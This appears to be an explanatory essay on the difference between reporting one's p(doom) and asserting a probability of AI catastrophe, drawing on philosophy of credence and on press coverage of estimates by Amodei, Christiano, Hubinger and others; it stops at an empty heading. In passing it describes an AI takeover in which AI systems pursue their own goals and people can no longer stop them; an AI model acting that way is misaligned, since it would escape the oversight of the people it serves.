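# "My p(doom) is 20 percent" and "the probability of doom is 20 percent": reporting a credence and asserting a probability in the AI risk debate

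## What is the difference between "my p(doom) is 20 percent" and "the probability of doom is 20 percent"?

P(doom) is shorthand for the probability that artificial intelligence causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, such as a lasting loss of control to AI systems. The notation comes from mathematics, where P(A) is the probability of an event A. AI researchers and their critics use this single number to compare how dangerous they think the technology is. They have never agreed on which outcome or period it covers, so one person's figure may be for extinction within ten years, while another's is for any AI disaster at any date.

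The first known use of "p(doom)" is in a comment that the programmer Tim Tyler left in May 2009 on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and probability where much of the early debate about AI risk took place. Tyler, a sceptic, wrote, "I was wondering why p(doom) has apparently been so consistently overestimated," and suggested attention-seeking as one reason. People can overestimate p(doom) only if it is separate from their estimates of it, so Tyler was using the term for a quantity that a speaker could get wrong. The usual phrase today is "my p(doom)".

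The term "p(doom)" stayed mostly among LessWrong readers and AI researchers until 2023. That year OpenAI released GPT-4, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, began to warn the public. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a mean of 14.4 percent and a median of 5 percent for human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within a hundred years. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has given a p(doom) of less than 0.01 percent, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has given one of more than 95 percent. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk gave a median of 25 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

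Estimates of p(doom) reached a mass audience in September 2026, after a researcher's resignation post drew more than 110 million views on X. Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), reported the reaction and described AI researchers as speaking a "probabilistic dialect" that sounds foreign to most people. Speakers of that dialect switch, usually without remarking on it, between "my p(doom) is 20 percent", which is about the speaker, and "the probability of doom is 20 percent", which is about the catastrophe.

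### When each sentence is true

A credence is a person's degree of confidence that something is true, expressed as a number from 0 to 1 or a percentage. Someone with a credence of 0.2 in doom is as confident of it as of drawing the red ball from a bag that holds one red ball and four white ones. "My p(doom) is 20 percent" is a credence report, a statement about the speaker's credence. "The probability of doom is 20 percent" is a bare probability assertion, which gives a probability without mentioning the speaker. To assert something is to put it forward as true, rather than to ask, suppose or joke about it. A speaker can assert either sentence, but she makes a different claim with each.

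Suppose Alice's credence in doom is exactly 20 percent. Her report, "my p(doom) is 20 percent", is then true whether AI turns out to be easy to control or a disaster is a month away, and even if she reached her number by misreading a chart. Philosophers dispute what would make the bare assertion, "the probability of doom is 20 percent", true. Two candidates are a chance out in the world and the support that the evidence gives. On most accounts Alice's being 20 percent confident is not enough, so if the correct figure is 2 percent, her assertion is false even though her report is true.

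The opposite can happen too. Bob's credence is 2 percent, but he tells a worried audience that his p(doom) is 20 percent. His report is false even if 20 percent is the correct probability.

| Speaker's credence | Correct probability, whatever fixes it | "My p(doom) is 20 percent" | "The probability of doom is 20 percent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | true | true |
| 20% | 2% | true | false |
| 2% | 20% | false | true |
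| 2% | 2% | false | false |

The two middle rows are possible only if "the probability" refers to something other than the speaker's own credence.

If Jacob Coxon is right, Bob has real counterparts. Coxon is the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic set off the September reaction. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, quotes his accusation that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. Any of them who give a number lower than their real credence are making false credence reports. An investigator could establish that from their private messages without learning anything about how dangerous AI is.

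A credence report is about the person who makes it, so LeCun and Yudkowsky can each state a p(doom) and both speak truly. But "the probability of doom is below 0.01 percent" and "the probability of doom is above 95 percent" cannot both be true of the same event on the same understanding of probability. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave a p(doom) of about 10 percent in 2023 and 12 percent in August 2025. Both reports can be true simply because he changed his mind. If he had said that the probability itself rose from 10 to 12 percent, he would have implied that the danger had changed, or at least the evidence for it.

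### "I think there is a 20 percent chance"

Many people who give a figure in public make a hedged probability claim instead of using either sentence. They put "I think" or "I would say" in front of a probability, as in "I think there is a 20 percent chance."

This mixed form can be read in two ways. The speaker may be reporting a belief, in which case her statement is true if she has that belief. Or she may be asserting the probability itself, using "I think" to show that she is not fully committed to it. English speakers often use "I think" in this second way. When a traveller asks when the train leaves and hears "I think it goes at nine", the answer is about the train. If the train leaves at half past eight, the person who answered was wrong, even though she did think it left at nine.

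Even on the first reading, the mixed form is not quite the same as "my p(doom) is 20 percent". The speaker reports a belief *about a probability*, and it is an open question whether having that belief is the same as being 20 percent confident of doom. She can also express two doubts, using the number for her doubt about whether doom will come and "I think" for a further doubt about the number. In a credence report, the second doubt would have to be about her own mind, as when someone is unsure whether she is 15 or 25 percent confident.

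The words alone do not show whether a speaker is reporting a credence or asserting a probability, but the context often helps. If an interviewer asks a guest for their personal odds, "I think there is a 20 percent chance" sounds like a report of the guest's credence. In a briefing on how dangerous AI is, the same words sound like a cautious claim about the danger.

### Buterin, Amodei and Christiano

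Buterin's statement is the easiest to classify. The Sizzltek wiki quotes his November 2023 post on X: "My p(doom) is around 0.1". He is reporting a credence, and "around" shows that he was not claiming an exact value. Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, gives a more exact figure but is just as clearly reporting a credence, since he presents the essay as an attempt to explain his beliefs about existential risk from AI. Two decimal places would be absurd in a measurement of the danger, but they are harmless in a report of one person's conclusion. Robins adds that he is not confident he "arrived at the right answer", so he assumes that there is a right answer and that his credence could differ from it even if he reports that credence accurately.

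The estimate that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave at an Axios summit in Washington in September 2025 belongs with the mixed form. The headline of Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) quotes him in the bare form: "There's a 25% chance that things go really, really badly". But Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* reproduces a post from the event that quotes him as saying "I think there's a 25% chance", and TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* has the same wording. A headline writer is much more likely to have dropped "I think" than two outlets are to have added it.

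The context suggests that Amodei was reporting his own belief, since the interviewer had asked for *his* p(doom) number. He answered that he hated the term. Axios explained that number to its readers as "the probability that things go south with AI", switching from the personal form to the impersonal one within a single sentence.

An older remark of Amodei's comes closer to the bare form. Asked whether he was an optimist or a pessimist, he told Fortune (2023) that his guess was that things would go really well, but added, "But there's a risk, maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong". He uses "guess" only for the good outcome and states the risk as something that exists. "Maybe" makes the number less definite but doesn't present it as his own estimate. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, made a bare assertion without softening it when he said on Lex Fridman's podcast in 2025 that "the underlying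 risk is actually pretty high", as Axios quotes him, though he gave no figure. In the same conversation, Fridman put his own p(doom) at about 10 percent.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in 2026, used the mixed form when he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he said he would start with his most important sentence, which began "I think there is a high risk of an AI takeover". He was speaking of a three-year period, and by a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge on Earth and people could no longer stop them. The occasion suggests that he was making a cautious claim about the danger, because a lecturer does not normally present his own state of mind as the most important thing he has to tell an audience. He put the "high" risk at "something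 like a coin flip" if development went on as fast as possible.

In the subtitle to this account, Wells has a top AI researcher saying that "AI will probably kill most of us", which goes well beyond the quoted words. Christiano called it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover or soon after one. He also told his listeners that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. The most likely cause can still have a probability far below 50 percent if heart disease, cancer and other causes divide the rest.

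A week later he gave a number for the coming year alone. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him as saying that the risk looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". The headline's "about 10%" is a fair summary, but it leaves out his opening "I would say" and is more precise than his choice between two orders of magnitude.

How much we can infer from a speaker's wording depends on whether they chose it deliberately. In 2023 Christiano told a podcast that "maybe you're getting more up to a 50-50 chance of doom" soon after human-level AI, with no "I think" in the clause. The next sentence that Fortune (2023) quotes from him is "I think maybe there's a 10 to 20% chance of A.I. takeover" in which most people die. He surely did not mean to switch from one kind of claim to the other. People speaking off the cuff use "I think" inconsistently,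 so a transcript is weak evidence of which claim they meant. The story's headline, *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (2023), left out both "I think" and "maybe". A written statement is better evidence, since the writer could see the words before publishing them.

### Evan Hubinger's post and its headlines

A post on X by Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, shows all of this. When Coxon resigned in September 2026, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct (Maxwell reproduces the post). "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means making AI that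 is far more capable than people act as people intend.

The sentence with the figure is in the mixed form. "It" has to mean the probability that AI kills everyone, although Hubinger had not mentioned a probability before. The ">" sets a floor, so a credence of 11 percent or 60 percent would fit the post. "Personally" contrasts with the "we" of the previous sentence. Hubinger ascribes to his colleagues the belief that AI *could* kill all humans, but the number is his alone. NDTV noted that this was his own estimate and not an official one from Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), his colleague Samuel Marks, who posted his own thread in response to Coxon, also said that he was writing in a personal capacity. Hubinger may therefore have written "personally" more because he was an employee than because of any view about what probabilities are.

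Fortune quoted Hubinger's whole sentence and only spelled out the ">". Axios paraphrased it closely, writing that "in his view" the odds of extinction within the decade were over 10 percent. Other outlets wrote that "he believes there is a more than 10% chance". That wording appears in the text of PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) and in the opening line of the CBS News story, as shared by lamplighter (2026) in *Anthropic Researcher says More Than 10% Chance AI 'could Kill All Humans'* on the Drudge Retort, a news forum. It keeps the 10 percent floor and the ten years but drops "personally", and so loses the contrast between Hubinger and his colleagues. It also removes an ambiguity, because Hubinger's "I think" could be a cautious way of asserting the probability, while a reporter who writes "he believes" is describing Hubinger's state of mind.

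Headline writers did the opposite. Under the headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), CBS News ran a summary with the words "says there's more than a 10% chance", although the article's first sentence had "believes". "Says there's" attributes a bare probability assertion to Hubinger. This is not exactly a misquotation, because on one reading of "I think" he did put the probability forward, but it removes every sign of his caution. Maxwell's headline also drops the ">", which turns a minimum into an estimate of 10 percent. Her summary adds the condition "without proper safeguards", which does not appear in the post she reproduces.

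Some versions changed the event as well as the attitude. PinkNews put "More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans in next 10 years" in quotation marks in its headline, as if Hubinger had written it. The radio station Gaydio opened its report with "There is a more than 10% chance that 'AI could kill all humans'" and named him only afterwards. Both applied the number to "could", which Hubinger had used in his first sentence without a number. On the natural reading, he gave the number for AI actually killing everyone. Taken strictly, a 10 percent chance that AI *could* kill everyone is a 10 percent chance that it will be able to, which is a weaker claim, though probably few readers took it that way.

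The reporting verb can also change a statement. Tom's Hardware, in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, wrote that Hubinger "has warned there is" such a chance and called this a "revelation". The headline of McGreevy (2026), *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, used "says", but Fox Business titled the web page "Senior Anthropic official admits AI extinction risk is greater than 10 percent". People can only admit what is true, so a journalist who writes that someone "admits" something is also asserting it. The page title therefore presented Hubinger's personal opinion as a fact about AI.

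## What could "the probability of doom is 20 percent" be a claim about?

When Alice says that the probability of doom is 20 percent, she might be describing a chance in the physical world, the support that some body of evidence gives, or the result of a calculation in a model. She might be describing her own credence in impersonal words. Or she might be expressing her confidence without describing anything. Titelbaum notes in *Precise Credences* that it is unclear whether every use of "probability" should get the same interpretation, so a reading that suits a physicist may not suit Alice.

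Doom is a hard case because it can happen at most once. An insurer can estimate the probability of a house fire by counting fires among similar houses, but nobody has a set of similar civilisations in which to count extinctions.

### An objective chance

An objective chance is a probability that exists in the world regardless of what anyone believes or has evidence for. The usual example is radioactive decay. An atom of radium-226 has a 50 percent chance of decaying within about 1,600 years, and such atoms had that chance before anyone knew about radioactivity. As a claim about chance, Alice's sentence is true if the present state of the world and the laws of nature together give doom a probability of 20 percent.

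Frequency theories of chance rule out a 20 percent chance of doom if our future is the only member of its class. They equate a probability with a proportion, such as the share of similar houses that burn down, and the proportion in a class of one is either 0 or 1. Huw Price (1981), in *The Problem of the Single Case*, starts from the common complaint that these theories cannot make sense of a probability for a single instance. Defenders of single-case chance answer that a chance is a tendency of a particular set-up, so a radium atom would have its chance of decaying even if no other radium atom had ever existed. On this view, repeated trials are evidence of the chance but do not constitute it.

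That makes Alice's sentence meaningful but does not help her find out whether it is true. Physicists know the chance for one atom because they have observed vast numbers of others. Without other Earths to observe, Alice would need a theory of AI development about as exact as quantum mechanics.

An example from Eric Swanson's *Probability in Philosophy of Language* raises a different problem. A man has bought four of the hundred tickets in a fair raffle. The raffle is deterministic, so the starting conditions settle who wins. Someone who has not heard the result can properly say there is a 4 percent chance that he won, even though she knows the objective chance is either 0 or 1. So she cannot be talking about the objective chance.

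Much of people's uncertainty about AI is of this kind. Suppose Alice thinks that doom is certain if today's training methods leave dangerous goals in AI systems, and impossible if they don't. She is 20 percent confident that they do. Whether they do is already a fact, though an unknown one, so she believes the objective chance of doom is either 1 or 0. Her 20 percent is the average of the two, weighted by her confidence (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0). If it were a claim about the objective chance, she would be asserting something she firmly believes is false.

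Defenders of chance can reply that an event can also have a chance relative to a less detailed description. A coin toss has a 50 percent chance of landing heads relative to a description that leaves out the exact motion of the thumb, even if that motion settles the outcome. Doom might likewise have a chance relative to the broad state of the AI industry. But somebody has to choose which details to leave out. If Alice leaves out whatever nobody has discovered yet, her "chance" is hard to distinguish from a measure of how strongly the available evidence indicates doom.

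### The support that the evidence gives

Alice's sentence could be a claim about evidential probability, which the philosopher D. H. Mellor, quoted in Seth Yalcin's *Epistemic Modals* (2007), describes as "how far evidence supports or counts against various hypotheses about the world". If so, it is true when the relevant evidence supports doom to degree 0.2, whatever her own credence is and whether or not doom comes. This reading also solves the raffle puzzle, since holding four of the hundred tickets in a fair draw supports a win to degree 0.04. Doom can happen only once, but Alice can still try to work out its evidential probability by weighing what people have learned about AI.

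She does need to decide whose evidence counts. Suppose she works at an AI company and has seen unpublished test results that Bob has not. The relevant evidence could be the speaker's own, in which case her 20 percent and his 2 percent may both be correct. It could be everything that the people in the conversation know between them, in which case neither can be sure of the figure until they have shared what they know. It could also include evidence that is easy to get but that nobody has looked at. Yalcin lists options like these for statements about what *might* be the case and finds it striking that the question has no obvious answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* covers two families of answers. Contextualists hold that the relevant evidence depends on the speaker's situation, while relativists hold that it depends on who is assessing the statement, so Alice's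 sentence could be true as she assesses it and false as Bob does.

In public debate, "the probability of doom is 20 percent" is probably best understood as a claim about the evidence that experts have. Yalcin gives the example "ozone depletion might be the cause of a late Antarctic spring." Hearers take this statement to be the result of research, and a layperson can sensibly say that she doesn't know whether ozone depletion might be the cause. Similarly, people who say "I don't know what the probability of doom is" don't mean that they don't know their own credence.

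Yalcin doubts that speakers of such sentences are describing anyone's evidence. He asks readers to suppose that there is no lead on Pluto and that nobody has any evidence on the question, and then to consider whether it is true that there might be lead on Pluto. Most people are inclined to say no. But if the sentence described what people's evidence leaves open, the answer should be yes, because nobody's evidence in the story rules lead out. A contextualist can reply that readers have accepted, for the sake of the story, that Pluto has no lead, and that this becomes part of the evidence by which they judge the sentence. That reply seems fair, though it means the relevant evidence can change very quickly.

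Even evidence that everyone accepts may not support any particular number. Kölbel (1997), in *Expressivism and the Syntactic Uniformity of Declarative Sentences*, contrasts two schools. Followers of John Maynard Keynes think that a body of evidence makes some degrees of belief correct and others incorrect. Subjectivists such as Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti require only that a person's degrees of belief cohere, for example that her credences in doom and in no doom add up to 1. For a subjectivist, two people could study the same evidence and arrive at 2 percent and 20 percent without either being mistaken.

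Defenders of evidential probability can point out that someone who knew about the four raffle tickets and was 90 percent confident that the man had won would be misjudging the evidence, however coherent her other opinions were. The evidence about AI is much harder to weigh and may support only a range of probabilities. If that range is 5 to 30 percent, Alice's mistake is being too precise, and "the probability of doom is between 5 and 30 percent" would be a true statement about the evidence.

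### The output of a model

Alice may have calculated her figure from a model. Suppose she puts the probability that companies build AI agents capable of overpowering humanity at 80 percent, the probability that those agents, if built, pursue goals nobody intended at 50 percent, and the probability that people fail to stop them, if both of those things happen, at 50 percent. Multiplying the three gives 20 percent. On this reading, "the probability of doom is 20 percent" is short for "the probability of doom in this model is 20 percent", and it is true if the multiplication is right.

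Anyone can know that, however rare the event, but knowing it doesn't show that 20 percent is the right figure. Bob can lower the last figure to 10 percent, get 4 percent, and be just as right about his model as Alice is about hers. The inputs are themselves probabilities, so we have to ask what each of them is about, too. And a listener who has never heard of the model will not take Alice to be talking about it.

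A modeller can answer that this requirement is too strong. Schwarz (2017), in *No interpretation of probability*, argues that probabilistic theories in science are meant to capture noisy relationships in the world, and that they can do so without an interpretation of their probabilities. People can trust a weather model without settling what "70 percent" refers to, because forecasters run it every day and compare its results with the rain. Alice could test parts of her model like that, for instance by counting how often training produces unintended goals in existing systems, but she cannot test its final output against a run of cases. To get from "20 percent in my model" to a conclusion about AI, she has to judge how good the model is, and that judgement is not one of the model's outputs.

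### A disguised report of the speaker's credence

Alice may mean the same thing by "the probability of doom is 20 percent" as by "my p(doom) is 20 percent". Her sentence would then report her credence, despite its impersonal wording, and it would be true if her credence is 20 percent. She is in a better position than anyone else to know her credence, and the rarity of doom doesn't prevent her from knowing it. This reading would also explain why people who have no theory of chance and no model still feel able to give a figure.

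If the probability of doom is Alice's credence, though, she could reduce it to 1 percent by taking a pill that made her cheerful and complacent. Defenders of this view can reply that "the probability" refers to the credence Alice has *now*, as she speaks, so the figure stays at 20 percent when she imagines herself on the pill. But the view is still odd, because when Alice wonders what the probability of doom is, she reads about AI systems, and she isn't trying to learn about her own confidence. The reply also doesn't answer the objection that Alice and Bob would no longer be disagreeing.

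Reports of other people's opinions are harder to explain. When Alice says "Bob thinks that doom is unlikely", she means that Bob has a view about doom, not about her credence or, it seems, his own. Contextualists in general face this objection, including those who think the speaker is describing evidence. Silk discusses it in *How to Embed an Epistemic Modal*, along with two related objections. He concedes that contextualists have underrated these objections and develops an improved contextualism in response.

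### The expression of a credence

A person in pain can let others know by saying "I am in pain" or by groaning. If she says it, she *reports* the pain. She is describing herself, and what she says is false if she is pretending. If she groans, she *expresses* the pain, which means that she shows it without stating that she has it. A groan can't be false, even if she fakes it, so it would make no sense to reply "that's not true".

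But a groan isn't about anything, and Alice's sentence is about doom, so Yalcin borrows a closer comparison from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. When Cleopatra says that Antony's fleet outnumbers the enemy's, she expresses a belief, but she is talking about the fleets, not her beliefs. Yalcin adds that if she says Antony's fleet *probably* outnumbers the enemy's, she expresses a high credence and is still talking about the fleets. He calls this view of probability talk credal expressivism. On this view, Alice expresses her 20 percent credence in doom without saying that she has it or describing anything else. Her sentence has no ordinary truth conditions. If Bob, whose credence is 2 percent, said the same thing, he would be insincere, but he would not have said anything false. There is also no fact for either of them to know, unless a credence can itself amount to knowledge.

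Price had defended a view of this kind in his 1981 thesis and presented it again in *Does 'probably' modify sense?* (1983). As Kölbel summarises that article, someone who says "Whirlwind will probably win" *partially* asserts that the horse will win, rather than fully asserting that it has a certain probability of winning. The word "probably" changes how strongly she asserts the claim without changing its content.

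The argument for this begins with Price's observation, in the thesis, that someone who calls an outcome probable will normally bet on it at even odds. On his account, she has a partial belief in the outcome, which explains the bet directly. If "it is probable that Whirlwind will win" instead describes something, the speaker has a full belief about something else, such as a chance. We then need to explain why that belief should make her act like someone who is fairly confident that Whirlwind will win. Price thinks that most theories explain this by appealing to what it is rational to do, and that they have trouble justifying the appeal.

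The main difficulty is that people also use probability sentences without expressing the corresponding credence. For example, someone might argue: "If the probability of doom is 20 percent, companies should stop building more powerful AI. The probability of doom is 20 percent. So companies should stop." Someone with a credence of 1 percent can accept the "if" sentence, since it does not commit her to any confidence in doom. But if the words "the probability of doom is 20 percent" get their meaning from being used to express a credence of 20 percent, they seem to mean one thing after "if" and another on their own. The argument would then rest on an ambiguity, and it plainly does not. Philosophers call this the Frege-Geach problem, after Gottlob Frege and Peter Geach. Price devoted a chapter of his thesis to it. Kölbel concludes that expressivists can solve it only by making a major concession,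 which is to give up the standard truth-conditional account of meaning for all sentences, not only the troublesome ones.

Swanson and Yalcin are willing to change the account of meaning. Swanson objects to theories that treat "probably" as a side comment on the rest of the sentence, because such words combine with other words in systematic ways. In his constraint semantics, the meaning of a sentence is a constraint on credences, which a person's state of mind either satisfies or doesn't. The constraint for Alice's sentence is that the credence in doom is 0.2. When she asserts the sentence, she is in effect advising her listeners to adopt that credence. When the sentence follows "if", it expresses the same constraint, but the speaker isn't recommending it. The listener considers states of mind that satisfy the constraint and asks what else a person in such a state would have to accept. The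 sentence has the same meaning in both places, so the argument about stopping is not ambiguous.

Yalcin's version is similar. "Probably *q*" places a condition on an assignment of probabilities, which the assignment meets if it gives *q* more than one half. He supports this with a test that any descriptive theory has to pass. It makes sense to say "suppose that doom will never come and that I am 90 percent confident it will", or "suppose that doom will never come and that today's evidence strongly suggests it will", because we can imagine people being misled. But "suppose that doom will never come and that it probably will" sounds like nonsense. If "probably" described the speaker's credence or the evidence, all three should be equally easy to imagine. Yalcin can explain the difference, because an assignment that accepts that doom will never come gives doom zero probability, so it cannot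 also give it more than one half.

But his examples use "probably" and "likely", and the noun "probability" behaves a little differently. "Suppose that doom will never come, although its probability today is 20 percent" is not obviously nonsense, at least if heard as a remark about a chance or about present evidence. Yalcin's test therefore supports expressivism about "doom is likely" more strongly than expressivism about "the probability of doom is 20 percent". His formal apparatus also leaves open what the probabilities measure. He notes that they could be degrees of confidence or degrees of evidential support, and suggests that each may suit different parts of ordinary probability talk. One reason is that people can *suppose* that rain is likely, and supposing, unlike believing, does not seem to come in degrees.

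Daniel Rothschild (2012), in *V-Expressing Credences*, argues that the Frege-Geach problem arises for any reasonable account of how we ascribe graded judgements to people, not only for expressivism. He thinks the solution is to model credences as imprecise. The model represents a person's state of mind by a set of probability assignments instead of a single one, and a probability claim holds of her if it holds on every member of the set. Suppose Alice's set gives doom everything from 10 to 30 percent. Then neither "doom is more than 20 percent likely" nor "doom is not more than 20 percent likely" holds of her. She has no view, which is different from rejecting the claim. If she had a single exact credence, one of the two would have to hold. The model also suits what people in the AI debate write. Evan Hubinger's ">10%", for example, fits any set whose members all give doom more than 10 percent.

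In *Grading Modal Judgment*, Charlow (2018) shows that imprecise credences do not explain how people can be more or less confident *of* probability claims. Alice might be 70 percent confident that the probability of doom is above 10 percent, and many speakers who put "I think" before a figure seem to be in a similar position. But the claim either holds or fails on each probability assignment in her set, so no assignment gives it 70 percent. If she is talking about evidential probability, her confidence is easy to explain, because she can be unsure how strong the evidence is. An expressivist needs a further theory, and Charlow offers one in which people can have credences in things that do not represent the world, including the meanings of probability sentences. These credences obey much the same rules as ordinary ones.

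### Which readings are about the world

Whether Hubinger had a fact to "admit", in the words of one web page title, depends on which kind of probability he meant. If he meant an objective chance, the fact is about where the world is heading. If he meant an evidential probability, the fact is partly about what researchers have learned about AI and partly about how strongly those findings support a prediction of extinction, which may be more like a matter of logic. A new test result could change the evidential probability without any change in the AI systems.

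If Hubinger was reporting a model's output, his statement was about the model, and it said something about AI only if he also vouched for the model. If it was a disguised credence report, it was about his own mind. If he was expressing a credence rather than reporting one, he was talking about extinction but made no claim that could be true or false, so he had nothing to admit.

"The probability of doom is 20 percent" is a claim about the danger itself only if "probability" means an objective chance or an evidential probability. A speaker has little hope of knowing the objective chance of doom, and she may believe that it is already close to 0 or 1. If she wants to make a claim about the world that she can defend with reasons, she does better to talk about the evidence, and she has to be ready to say whose evidence she means.

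## Is a 20 percent credence the same as a belief that the probability is 20 percent?

Suppose Alice says "my p(doom) is 20 percent" and a critic shows that the probability of doom is nowhere near 20 percent. Alice could reply that she was only reporting her own confidence. That defense is much weaker if being 20 percent confident of doom is the same as believing that the probability of doom is 20 percent, because she has then said that she believes the claim the critic refuted. Someone who says "I believe the bridge is safe" also makes a true statement about herself, but she ought to give up the belief once an engineer shows her the cracks. If a credence is a different state of mind from a belief about probability, Alice may be able to keep hers, since she could be 20 percent confident of doom without having any view about "the probability".

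Elizabeth Jackson's *The Cognitive Science of Credence* surveys three accounts of how credences relate to beliefs. On the credence-first view, to believe something is to be confident enough of it. On the belief-first view, a credence is a belief, usually one about a probability. Dualists hold that people have both beliefs and credences and that neither reduces to the other.

Only the belief-first view threatens Alice's answer. On this view, the number is part of what she believes. Most Bayesians, who use probabilities to model how confident a rational person is, reject it. They think that Alice and a pessimist at 90 percent have the same attitude toward doom and differ only in how strong that attitude is, much as two people can want the same job to different degrees.

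### A chance of either 5 or 65 percent

It matters a great deal which kind of probability the belief is supposed to be about. Suppose Alice thinks that the objective chance of doom depends on whether today's safety methods will still work on much more capable systems. If they will, the chance is 5 percent. If they won't, it is 65 percent. She gives the first possibility a weight of 3/4 and the second a weight of 1/4. Her credence in doom should be the weighted average:

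0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.65 = 0.0375 + 0.1625 = 0.20

The calculation relies on the Principal Principle, a rule associated with the philosopher David Lewis. Roughly, the rule is that if you know the objective chance of an event and have no better information, your credence in the event should equal that chance.

So Alice is 20 percent confident of doom and also certain that the chance of doom is not 20 percent. Her credence can't be a belief that the chance is 20 percent, because she believes it isn't. A critic who proved that the chance isn't 20 percent would tell her nothing new, so she would have no reason to change her credence.

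The result is different if "probability" means evidential probability. If Alice's evidence supports the 5 percent hypothesis to degree 3/4 and the 65 percent hypothesis to degree 1/4, then by the same arithmetic it supports doom to degree 0.2. She can consistently believe that the evidential probability is exactly 20 percent and that the chance is something else. Defenders of the belief-first view, such as Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024) in *Belief about Probability*, therefore say that credences are beliefs about evidential probability.

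### Moon and Jackson's version

Moon and Jackson (2020), in *Credence*, propose that having a credence of 0.2 in doom is the same as believing that the probability of doom is 0.2. They treat vaguer credences the same way. Being confident that it will rain is believing that rain is likely, and having any credence above zero in rain is believing that it might rain. Only Moon holds this view. Jackson is a dualist about belief and credence, but agreed with him that philosophers had dismissed the view too quickly.

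Moon and Jackson use an arithmetic example to explain the kind of probability they have in mind. Before multiplying, Fred says it is very unlikely that 567 × 123 = 69,741. Afterward, he says it is very likely. Both remarks seem correct, even though the equation is a necessary truth and so, on an objective interpretation, had a probability of 1 all along. They stipulate that the belief that makes up a person's credence is about what is probable given *that person's* evidence.

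Moon and Jackson's main argument is that beliefs about probability can explain what credences are used to explain. Someone who is 70 percent confident of rain will normally pay up to about 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and so will someone who believes that rain is 70 percent likely. The view would also explain why it sounds wrong to say "Fred is confident that it will rain, but he doesn't believe it is likely". "My p(doom) is 20 percent, but I don't believe there is a 20 percent chance of doom" sounds wrong too, at least until the speaker explains that by "chance" she means an objective chance and tells the story about 5 and 65 percent. Moon and Jackson count the oddity as only some support, since a remark can be odd without being contradictory.

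Buchanan and Dogramaci argue from the way people talk that the probability is part of what a person believes. We ordinarily ascribe an exact credence by saying that Willem "thinks there's a 90% chance of rain", which puts the number into what he thinks. They say that "Willem is 90 percent confident" is invented language. They also point out that assertion doesn't come in degrees. A forecaster who says that rain is very likely isn't asserting anything more strongly than one who says that rain is unlikely, so the difference must lie in what they assert. If we trust the forecaster, we can believe what she told us, so our belief must include the probability too.

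Huw Price would reject the step about assertion, since on his account someone who says "probably" only partially asserts that the event will happen. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that people have beliefs about probability. A dualist can agree and still say that the confidence that guides Alice's choices is a separate state that usually matches those beliefs.

A better reason to identify the two is that doing so explains why some combinations of credences are irrational. If Alice is 20 percent confident of doom but only 10 percent confident of "doom or some lesser disaster", she has made a mistake. Bayesians often explain such mistakes with decision theory. Buchanan and Dogramaci explain this one more briefly by saying that she believes two things that can't both be true. Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, also defends a version of the identity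 view but is more cautious about this explanation, noting that it works only if the everyday concept of probability obeys the mathematical rules, and that this needs its own argument.

### Why Buchanan and Dogramaci changed it

On Moon and Jackson's version, Alice believes that doom is 20 percent likely given her evidence, while Bob believes that it is 2 percent likely given his. Both beliefs can be true, so they no longer seem to disagree. The same problem arises when one person changes their mind. The version implies that when Vitalik Buterin raised his p(doom), he went from a belief about his old evidence to a belief about his new evidence, and the second doesn't contradict the first.

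Buchanan and Dogramaci solve this by leaving the evidence out of what Alice believes. They compare two children in different time zones who both think it is noon. Whether each child is right depends on that child's time zone, but neither needs any beliefs about time zones. In the same way, Alice believes simply that the probability of doom is 20 percent, and a body of evidence determines whether she is right.

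Whoever assesses the belief that the probability of doom is 20 percent should use the evidence they have at the time, as relativists hold about probability statements, so the belief isn't tied to any particular person's evidence. More formally, the belief is true or false relative to a pair ⟨*w*, *i*⟩, where *w* determines how plausible each hypothesis is before any evidence comes in, and *i* is a body of evidence. "The probability of doom is 20 percent" is true relative to the pair if updating the initial plausibility of doom on *i* gives 20 percent.

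Suppose Carol's evidence supports doom to degree 0.15. She should judge that Alice and Bob are both mistaken. If she learns something that raises the degree to 0.2, she should judge that Alice was right. But no evidence could entitle her to say that both are right. This is how Buchanan and Dogramaci explain why Alice and Bob disagree.

The change also removes some of the protection Alice gets from saying "my". For Moon and Jackson, her credence is a belief about her own evidence, whereas her listeners may take "the probability of doom is 20 percent" to be about a wider body of evidence. Moon and Jackson notice this gap. A spy who overhears someone say "there is probably no spy here" can correctly think this is false, even if everything the speaker knows supports it well. Likewise, a critic who has seen alarming unpublished test results could refute the public claim about doom without showing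 that Alice is wrong about her own evidence. On Buchanan and Dogramaci's version, the critic should judge her belief by his own evidence and call it false, though she can still say that she reasoned well from what she knew.

### One proposition or many

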